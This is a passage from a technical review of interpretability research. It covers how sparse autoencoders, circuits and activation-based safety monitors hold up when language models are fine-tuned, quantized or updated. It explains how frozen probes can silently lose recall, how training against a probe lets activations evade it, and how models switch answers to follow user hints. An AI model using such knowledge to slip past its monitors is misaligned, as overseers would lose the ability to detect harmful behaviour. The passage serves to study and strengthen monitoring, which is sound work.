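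The argument is weaker as a claim about what an SAE can represent, because the data can override a prior. The encoder reads an activation that already contains context, so the same feature can stay active for a whole paragraph. The prior fixes the number of active features in a TopK SAE, but a ReLU SAE can use more features late in a text if the better reconstruction outweighs the sparsity penalty. The standard objective doesn't reward keeping a feature active from one token to the next.

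The proposed remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

h_t ≈ p_t + n_t

An attention step computes the predictable part p_t from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder, the new part n_t, and only this part has to be sparse. On web text, the method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B activations as accurately as the best ordinary SAE tested.

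To see what each part captured, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations themselves into slow and fast changes. The predictable part scored 0.75 for similarity to the slow changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, while ordinary SAE features scored between 0.35 and 0.37. In stories, the predictable part changed mainly when one event ended and another began. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary SAE features followed the misleading one.

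The drawback is that the predictable part isn't sparse, so nobody can read it as a short list of active features. Lubana and colleagues still assume that the new part is independent from token to token, an assumption they acknowledge may also be wrong.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a simpler change. They reserved 20 per cent of the features for content that persists across tokens and added a training reward for keeping these features similar at neighbouring tokens. When they joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, these features changed where the passages met, while those of a standard SAE changed at almost every token.

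### Features with their own timescales

Both of those methods fix in advance which part of the SAE carries lasting information. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead learns a timescale for each feature during training. The paper first reports that after an ordinary SAE feature became active, later activations continued to point partly in its direction. This trace faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents, so it reflects the subject of the text as well as the grammar of the sentence.

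In their design, each feature j has a running state s_j:

s_j(t) = λ_j s_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's strength at the current token and λ_j is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The rule is the same as the scalar version of Mamba's gate, except that λ_j stays fixed after training. Once the feature stops being active, its state halves every token if λ_j is 0.5 and every 69 tokens if λ_j is 0.99. The SAE reconstructs the activation from these states, so λ_j becomes high only where carrying a feature forward helps reconstruct activations at later tokens.

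Most features were fast. Luo and colleagues also trained probes to identify a text's subject from a limited number of features. Probes on the slowest features did almost as well as probes on features chosen using subject labels. But the slow features were harder to label from single passages. On Gemma-2-2B, their interpretability score was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fast half of the dictionary.

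This matters for monitoring because the evidence of an attack may appear long before its effect. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, and the agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues replayed records of such attacks through Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes at the last token of the suspicious text and applied them without retraining up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and on ordinary SAE features were the most accurate at first but fell towards chance as the distance grew, while the probe on slow features kept more of its accuracy.

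All the attacks in the test had failed, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a harmful action. But Gemma was reading records of another model's work, so the experiment doesn't show that the slow features influence an agent's own decisions.

### An old SAE on a retrained model

When a developer trains the language model further, the SAE can stay frozen, which at least removes the problem of seeds. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained the model by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics and programming problems, and used a frozen SAE with 65,536 features to help decide which tokens in a solution deserved credit. Afterwards they fed identical solutions to the old and new models and asked how many of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the top 1,000. They also measured the cosine between each activation and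 its reconstruction. GRPO and GSPO are the two reinforcement learning algorithms they used:

| Solutions | Algorithm | Top 1,000 features kept | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GRPO | 94.3% | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| Mathematics | GSPO | 94.8% | 0.957 | 0.940 |
| Programming | GRPO | 96.6% | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| Programming | GSPO | 97.1% | 0.952 | 0.949 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAE is robust to this training, but the cosines understate the change. A reconstruction with cosine c misses at least 1 − c² of the activation's squared length, however it is scaled. For mathematics with GRPO, 1 − c² rises from about 8 to 13 per cent. The model could be storing what it has just learned in the part of the activation that the SAE newly fails to reconstruct.

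The overlap figures are based on how often features are active, not on where they are active. Suppose a feature labelled "division" is active on 2 per cent of tokens, all of them in division steps. After training, it is still active on 2 per cent of tokens, but half of those are in passages where the model checks its answer, so the feature stays in the top 1,000 even though its label is now wrong half the time. A better test would correlate each feature's strength on the same tokens before and after training, as Lim and colleagues did for different seeds.

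Even a perfect correlation would not show what the feature does, because the later layers may have changed how they respond to it. For example, a feature for uncertainty that used to produce a cautious answer might now make the model restart the problem. Ablating the feature in both versions of the model could reveal such a change.

The top 1,000 features are also only 1.5 per cent of the dictionary. Features for punctuation or common words probably stay frequent after almost any training, while a feature for a rare danger would never be frequent enough to be included. The training was mild, lasting 250 steps and including a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs. The measured runs also rewarded the model partly through the SAE's features, which might have helped preserve them. Zhao and colleagues didn't report the overlap for ordinary reinforcement learning without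 the SAE.

How well an existing SAE fits a changed model depends on the kind of change as well as its size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies existing SAEs to models after pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero to make a model cheaper to run. In Gemma 3 1B, the SAE failed to explain 1.1 per cent of the variance in activations before pruning. Removing half the weights with Wanda, a method that takes the size of the activations into account, raised this to 2.4 per cent. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7 per cent and reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. The paper recommends continuing to use existing SAEs after moderate pruning with Wanda. That is reasonable for reconstructing activations, but whether the feature labels still apply would need a separate check.

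Frozen SAEs can also be used to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses them to find which features of Gemma 3 1B change when it is fine-tuned on each of four tasks. As the paper notes, the SAE is fixed, so any change in feature strengths must come from the model. But a frozen SAE has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning adds. Such a concept can appear only as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error, so a list of disrupted features may describe it badly.

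### Following features through pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text, changes the weights far more than 250 steps of reinforcement learning. One way to study these changes is to train a separate SAE on each saved checkpoint and match the features. As with SHAP values in market models, the differences between checkpoints have to be compared with the differences between seeds on the same checkpoint. If two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds share only 42 per cent of their features, a low overlap between checkpoints could be due entirely to the seeds.

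Using the same seed for every SAE only partly solves the problem, because some of the agreement may then come from the shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for all the Gemma Scope SAEs, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match features between layers.

Researchers have since tried to keep one set of features across checkpoints. An early method, in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), trains a continuing series of SAEs to follow features as the model learns. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses a crosscoder, an SAE that reads the activations of several checkpoints together. Each feature has one strength but a separate decoder direction for every checkpoint. For two checkpoints, the lengths of these directions show where the feature belongs:

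relative norm = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0 means that the feature exists mainly in the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means that it exists mainly in the second, and a value near 0.5 means that it exists in both. The study found that features tended to detect particular tokens at first and represent more abstract concepts later. Its method works less well for checkpoints that are far apart, where more of the crosscoder's features are never active.

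A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction rotates, because each checkpoint has its own decoder. It is less suited to a feature whose meaning changes, because the two checkpoints share one activation per feature for each token. A feature that responds to different words after training will probably show up as two features, one that disappears and one that emerges.

*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) tests the alternatives on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. It studies the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint described the final weights well but failed on early ones. Separate SAEs could describe each checkpoint, but they needed many more active features, and a feature number didn't refer to the same feature across checkpoints. A dictionary trained on all the checkpoints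 together described both early and late weights with one set of feature numbers, but it needed extra encoder and decoder weights for every checkpoint. A developer who wants to follow a feature through training this way therefore has to save checkpoints along the way.

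## Circuits in language models during fine-tuning

Researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular output, because even a stable dictionary of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom left the office, Anna handed a letter to", a language model should continue with "Tom". Researchers want to know which parts of the network produce that name, and whether the same parts still do so after fine-tuning.

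### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first draw the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the part of each layer that processes every token's activation separately). A connection carries the output of one component to a later one. To test a connection, they write a second prompt with the opposite answer, here by changing the end to "Tom handed a letter to". They run the model on the first prompt, but make one connection carry the value it had on the second. If L(x) is the model's score for "Tom" minus its score for "Anna" on prompt x, the effect of connection e is

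I(e) = |L(x | do(e)) − L(x)|

where do(e) means that they have replaced the value on e. They keep every connection whose effect exceeds a threshold τ. As a check, they replace the values on all the other connections at once and see whether the model still answers "Tom".

Testing connections individually is slow because there are so many. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8B. Most studies therefore estimate each connection's effect from the gradient, which measures how L changes when the value on that connection changes slightly. Estimating all the effects this way takes only a few passes through the network.

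The basic test also misses backup connections. If two connections carry the same information and either is enough to produce the answer, replacing one changes nothing, so the test discards both. Running the model on the second prompt and restoring one connection at a time finds both, because either connection alone brings the answer back.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes to the prompts or settings used to find a circuit can produce very different circuits from the same network. A circuit may therefore look different after fine-tuning even if it has not changed.

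### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through ten epochs (passes through the training data) of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained all the weights on a target task, together with a set of science questions meant to preserve the model's other abilities. To compare the circuit before and after, they defined the circuit distance:

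distance = Σ_e |I_old(e) − I_new(e)|

They also defined circuit stability, which uses only one version of the model. They draw two random samples, s and s′, each a fifth of the task's examples, find a circuit from each, and compute the rank correlation ρ between the two lists of effects:

stability = average of ρ(C_s, C_s′)

A value of 1 means that both samples put the connections in the same order of importance.

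Suppose a network has three connections. The table gives their effects before training, after two possible kinds of training, and in a second sample taken before training:

| Connection | Before | After, case 1 | After, case 2 | Before, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance from first column | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

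With a threshold of 0.2, the original circuit is A and B. In case 1, it becomes B and C. In case 2, every effect doubles, perhaps because the model has become more confident, but the circuit is still A and B. The distance is 1.0 in both cases. Chen and colleagues divide the distance by the largest range of effects to make tasks comparable, but using one constant per task would still give these two cases equal distances.

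The last column shows the sampling noise. The two samples rank the connections A, B, C and A, C, B, so the stability is 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The samples are also 0.4 apart even though the weights are identical, so only about 0.6 of the distance in case 1 is good evidence of change.

The circuits in Mistral-7B moved even for tasks the model had already mastered. For three tasks, Chen and colleagues kept only 500 questions that the model answered correctly before training. They compared these with three tasks on which it had scored below 40 per cent. Distances are in units of 0.00001:

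| Task | Accuracy before | Change, points | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a pronoun | 100% | −2.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Judging sentiment | 100% | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Resolving a reference | 100% | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Logical expressions | below 40% | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic | below 40% | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Grammatical agreement | below 40% | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

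On average, attention components moved about 60 per cent as far on the mastered tasks as on the others. The model also became slightly worse at the mastered tasks, so some of the movement may reflect lost skill.

Chen and colleagues don't report the distance between two samples at unchanged weights, which would show how much of the measured distance is noise. Their stability figures give a limited indication. After training, the stability of the attention components was between 0.80 and 0.85 on the mastered tasks but only between 0.45 and 0.53 on the others, so the smaller distances are probably more reliable.

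A run on the induction task alone (continuing repeated patterns) shows that distance can be misleading partway through training. After two epochs the distance was 1.33, but stability had fallen from 0.63 to 0.16, so two samples from the same weights hardly agreed on which connections mattered. By the tenth epoch stability was 0.89 and the distance 1.35, which is much better evidence that the circuit had moved. Accuracy also fell to zero for three epochs before recovering to 0.88, a drop that a developer making a routine update would try to avoid.

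### Do skills move while knowledge stays?

Attention components moved further than MLP components on every task in the table except choosing a pronoun. Chen and colleagues connect this to earlier research that associates attention with skills, such as continuing a pattern, and MLPs with factual knowledge. They conclude that skills migrate to new components during training while knowledge mostly stays in place. To test this, they compared two skills with two collections of facts:

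| Task | Gain in accuracy, points | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (skill) | 23.6 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list (skill) | 33.6 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 15.5 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 18.5 | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The circuits for skills moved further, but the model also learned more on those tasks. Results on the tasks it had already mastered suggest that circuits move less when there is less to learn. A fair comparison would use tasks with matched gains in accuracy.

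The paper says that skill tasks caused negligible change in the MLPs, but its figures show the MLP components moving nearly twice as far on skills as on facts. Attention moved about two to three times as far as the MLPs on all four tasks, whether the model was learning skills or facts. Part of this gap may arise because the formula adds up changes over all connections, and attention has far more components than the MLPs. The evidence supports the narrower claim that attention connections changed more than MLP connections in these runs.

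The study also tested whether an old circuit is useful for planning an update. Some developers find the circuit for a task, freeze everything outside it and train only the rest, hoping to preserve other abilities. Chen and colleagues did this for arithmetic with circuits of 500 to 4,000 components. Accuracy ended between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 when they trained the same number of random components. Training the components of a circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked better. These results are stronger evidence than the distances that the old circuit was out of date, because they don't depend on the choice of distance measure. Using the later circuit isn't practical, though, because the developer would have to fine-tune the model once just to find it.

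### The same parts and the same computation

Case 1 in the three-connection example could also occur if A and C swapped roles without changing the computation. The circuit distance would still be 1.0. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott (2025) asks when two models have the same circuit, and the answer depends on whether "same" refers to the parts or to the computation.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that a model can keep performing the same computation even when the components that carry it out change. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights during pretraining on 300 billion tokens. In one of the smaller models, an attention head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model continued to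 solve the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

The algorithm has three steps. Some attention heads detect that a name has appeared twice, a second group uses this to steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the name that remains. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues searched again for the heads performing each step and measured how much of the model's performance depended on that step. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step, and it did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

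That result is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one simple task in small models, without fine-tuning. The team also tested for an algorithm they already knew from the end of training, so they could have missed a second method working alongside it. But the result shows why a large circuit distance doesn't prove that a model solves a task in a new way.

Studies of fine-tuning disagree about how much of a circuit is new. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how Llama-7B keeps track of which object belongs where. Three fine-tuned versions used the original circuit for the same purpose, with additional components doing the same jobs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that such studies choose tasks the model can already do. They fine-tuned models on mathematical problems the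 models initially did badly on. Many of the circuits' components remained, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. The changes became smaller as training went on.

The connections that changed were mostly in the middle layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that middle-layer attention heads differ most between models trained from different seeds. Changes in these layers therefore need to be compared especially carefully with noise.

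*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared circuits before and after training for reasoning and identified "emergent" heads, which appear only in the later circuit. If heads are included in a circuit when their effect exceeds a threshold τ, a head can count as emergent just because its effect increased, for example from 0.19 to 0.21 when τ is 0.2.

The kind of training may also matter. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. After two epochs, the model still used 59.0 per cent of the original circuit's heads with supervised fine-tuning and 72.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. But these circuits are so large that they overlap a good deal by chance. In another comparison, the circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained 46 per cent of all the model's heads, so a random selection of that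 size would include about 46 per cent of the original circuit's heads. The measured overlap was 52 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the overlap was 68 per cent, against about 51 per cent by chance. The reinforcement-learning model had started from the supervised one, so either reinforcement learning restored some of the original heads or the search identified a somewhat different set of heads the second time.

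The clearest evidence that existing components can acquire a new use comes from Gupta, Zhang and Jin's *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026). They studied cases where a user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and the model switches from a correct answer to B. They took the outputs of eight attention heads from a run without the hint and inserted them into a run with it. In three models this reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches, while doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

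The heads were present before the models were trained as assistants. Most of the pretrained models followed hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly at all. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. It then followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The heads that were responsible for hint-following in Meta's chat model also accounted for more than half of the switches in this fine-tuned model. An auditor who tested the pretrained model only in chat format would have missed a circuit that a small update could bring into use.

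The final reinforcement learning stage also changed how strongly the circuit acted, increasing the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, the team swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. In each model, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other model's level. So the change was largely in where these layers directed attention. The result is limited to multiple-choice questions, since the circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

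### A fixed network with new inputs

If the weights stay fixed, the network can't reorganise, but a circuit search on new inputs may still find a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Certified Circuits*. For a class such as "African crocodile", they took 50 photographs and searched for the channels (units that each respond to one visual pattern) that mattered most. They repeated the search 1,000 times, each time deleting each photograph with a probability of 60 per cent, and kept only the channels selected in more than 95 per cent of the runs. They prove, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one photograph would not change which channels this procedure keeps.

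The guarantee doesn't cover a real distribution shift, so they tested that separately. They searched again using pictures of the same classes in unusual settings, blurred pictures and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Then they measured the overlap between the old circuit V and the new one V′:

overlap = |V ∩ V′| / |V ∪ V′|

If two circuits have 100 channels each and share 60, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than those from an ordinary search. The exception was a set of pictures of objects outside the classifier's categories, where overlap varied widely for both methods. This is unsurprising, because those pictures don't contain the object whose circuit the search is meant to find.

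Repeating the certified search on the original photographs with different random deletions gave an average overlap of 0.973. This is a useful baseline, but it understates the noise because every run started from the same 50 photographs. Comparing two separate sets of ordinary crocodile photographs would show how much of the change comes from the shift rather than from using different photographs.

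The paper's accuracy figures are much less impressive than they look, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures assigned to its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the whole network 7 per cent. The circuits also scored 98 per cent on pictures of objects outside the classifier's categories, where no answer can be right.

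In GPT-2 Small, a certified circuit with 13 per cent of the connections was enough for perfect accuracy on ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. When the prompts contained distracting clauses, the best certified circuit used 49 per cent. A circuit found on simple sentences may therefore be only part of what the network needs for harder ones.

Sun introduced the stability measure that Chen and colleagues adapted, and used it to study generalization. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who compare random samples of one task, Sun compares different versions of the task, so a low value can reflect a change in the inputs as well as noise. Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and found the effects of Gemma-2-2b's connections on each group. The model relied on different connections when the longer number came first than when it came second.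 Its accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders, although the sum is the same.

Sun found a similar weakness in phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" never changes its value, but when brackets were added, the model used measurably different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent. A stable circuit is desirable only if the correct method stays the same, and brackets can change the value of an expression that contains both "and" and "not", so a different circuit may be appropriate there.

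This link between stability and generalization is a correlation. When a model guesses on long sums, estimates of which connections matter may be noisy, so poor performance could be causing the low stability. Sun also acknowledges that two different circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

The studies of Mamba and Chronos didn't trace circuits connection by connection, and the Mamba study's supposed bear-market circuit disappeared under better controls. A comparable test would freeze a market model that can forecast, find its circuits on calm and crisis days, and compare their overlap with the overlap between circuits found on two sets of calm days. The two calm sets should come from different months, because neighbouring days share most of the 60-day history that a model like the Mamba network takes as input.

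## Safety probes after a language model is updated

An analyst who suspects that fine-tuning has moved a circuit can search for it again. A company that runs an activation monitor has less time, because the monitor scores every request as it arrives. If an update shifts the activations, the scores may still look normal even if they no longer correlate well with harm. New inputs can also make a probe fail, as Google found with its misuse probes, but after an update a probe can fail on requests it used to classify correctly.

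### Rotations, shifts and lost signals

Suppose a model's activation for each request is a pair of numbers. Harmful requests are scattered around (2, 0) and harmless ones around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe uses the first number as its score and flags any request that scores above 0.

If harmful requests have an average score of m and harmless ones an average of n, then

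recall = Φ(m)

AUC = Φ((m − n) / √2)

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the probe flags, and Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Rotating every activation by an angle θ changes the averages to 2 cos θ and −2 cos θ. Shifting every activation along the first axis changes both averages by the same amount.

| Change | Average scores (harmful, harmless) | Recall | Harmless requests flagged | AUC |
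|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 60° | 1, −1 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Shift by −3 | −1, −5 | 16% | almost none | 0.998 |
| Shift by +3 | 5, 1 | almost 100% | 84% | 0.998 |

A rotation lowers the AUC because it narrows the gap between the two groups' scores, but a shift leaves the gap at 4 and so doesn't change the AUC, even when the monitor misses 84 per cent of harmful requests.

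An affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b, can undo both changes. The 90-degree rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x), and a matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) reverses it. After the shift by −3, adding (3, 0) is enough. To find A and b without labels, the company runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and minimises

Σ ‖A h_new + b − h_old‖²

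The old probe then reads A h_new + b instead of h_new. Researchers call this repair realignment.

No map helps if the update destroys the signal. Suppose the update moves the centres of both groups to (0, 0). Harmful and harmless requests then look alike in every direction, and even a new probe trained on labelled examples could only guess. After a rotation or a shift, a new probe would work as well as the old one did before the update. Retraining a probe is therefore a good way to tell whether the signal has moved or been lost.

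How far a probe's direction turns in a real model depends on the update. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes for evaluation awareness at several training stages of Olmo, a family of open models. The probes for the versions after the base model had almost the same direction as each other, with cosines of at least 0.998 (angles below 4 degrees). Between the base model and the later versions, the cosine was 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the model with 7 billion weights and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the one with 32 billion. A cosine compares only directions, so it doesn't measure a shift.

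Larger changes can occur when developers train a model against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the activations shifted and evaded a frozen probe, while the directions of probes retrained after each update rotated by up to about 90 degrees. The angle alone doesn't prove that the old direction had stopped working, because many directions may separate the same two groups, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

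### Twelve updates to two models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of routine updates. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them without retraining to updated versions of the same models. The probes served as four monitors, built to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests mixed with similar safe ones. Duan calls the last one a refusal monitor.

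Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. With four bits, for example, a stored weight can take only 16 values. The methods differ mainly in how they choose those values and whether they also compress the activations.

Six updates used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

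W′ = W + B A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, which Duan used, B and A together contain only 131,072. Duan trained one version on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on removing personal information from text. Duan tested each version twice, once with B and A kept separate and once with their product merged into W.

The twelfth update was QLoRA, which quantizes W to four bits and then trains B and A on top of it. Duan used it only for the refusal training.

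With six layers and five probes per layer, the design gave 2,880 test cases. Gemma lacked public versions for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520:

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
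| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large in both models. This makes sense because quantization is designed to preserve what the network computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

The exact percentages are less certain than 2,520 cases would suggest. The five probes for each layer learned from overlapping samples of the same data, and the merged LoRA models are numerically almost the same as the separate ones. The fine-tuning results therefore rest on eight trained updates, four for each model. The QLoRA and LoRA figures are also not directly comparable, because the QLoRA figure covers only refusal training, while the LoRA figure averages over all three kinds of training. Some of the gap between 43 and 54 per cent may come from this difference in training data.

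The kind of update mattered most, but the results also varied widely between monitors:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

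These rates include quantization, which made up a third of the cases and caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, the privacy monitor's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in at least 82 per cent of cases. Duan suggests that personal information depends on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. One of the three LoRA datasets also directly retrained how the models handle personal information. The privacy monitor started with the lowest AUC, so it took a smaller drop than the other monitors to reach 0.70.

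The refusal monitor's stability may not generalise. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on the same collection of safe and unsafe requests and fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse. The AUC of their ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. They used different refusal data, which may be enough to explain the difference.

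Most of the lost accuracy in Duan's study came from drift. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations, and the new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. The main results could understate the problem for monitors that read a model's responses. In a separate check of 12 cases, probes on responses lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

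Duan also tried to predict which monitors would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes. Checking the 30 per cent of cases with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing cases did.

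To test the predictions on new kinds of update, Duan held out one family of updates at a time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. But when merged LoRA was held out, the training data still contained the nearly identical results for separate LoRA. In a fairer test, which held out a whole model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so a company with a new model would gain little from using this predictor instead of a table of past averages.

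Both models are small, at 2 and 7 billion weights, and Duan acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other models. A frontier developer may also train all of a model's weights, and for much longer than Duan trained these adapters, so the failure rate after a major update could be quite different.

### What a test based on AUC misses

A deployed monitor uses a fixed threshold, but AUC does not measure performance at any single threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

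None of the 18 met Duan's criteria for a failed monitor, and no AUC changed by more than 0.006. But in 11 of them the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. Five of the cases show the range:

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
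| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, next fine-tuning stage | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first case, false alarms rose from about 1 to 15 per cent of harmless prompts. A company would notice that quickly because its users would complain. The last case is more dangerous. The share of harmful prompts that the monitor missed rose from about a quarter to nearly two thirds after the update, and the only visible sign was fewer alarms.

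Large changes were common when a base model became a chat model and less common between later versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cases in the study's first phase, which mostly covered base models turned into chat models. It changed that much in 3 of 9 cases in the second phase, which covered later updates. This matches the Olmo directions, which hardly moved after the base stage. However, Shire and Kim warn that the two phases also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

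Shire and Kim's AUCs were stable, while those in Duan's study often dropped. This may be partly because the probes were designed differently. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over the prompt's tokens and chose the best layer. Duan trained on at most about 600 prompts, used only the last token's activations and counted six fixed layers equally. Duan's 43 per cent is therefore probably too high for a carefully built monitor, at least when measured by AUC.

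AUC can also understate the effect of a rotation when the threshold is strict. In the two-number example, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless requests catches 95 per cent of harmful ones. After the 60-degree rotation, the AUC is still 0.92, but a new threshold with the same false-alarm rate catches only 37 per cent. Similarly, in Duan's results for harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, while recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent fell by 10 percentage points.

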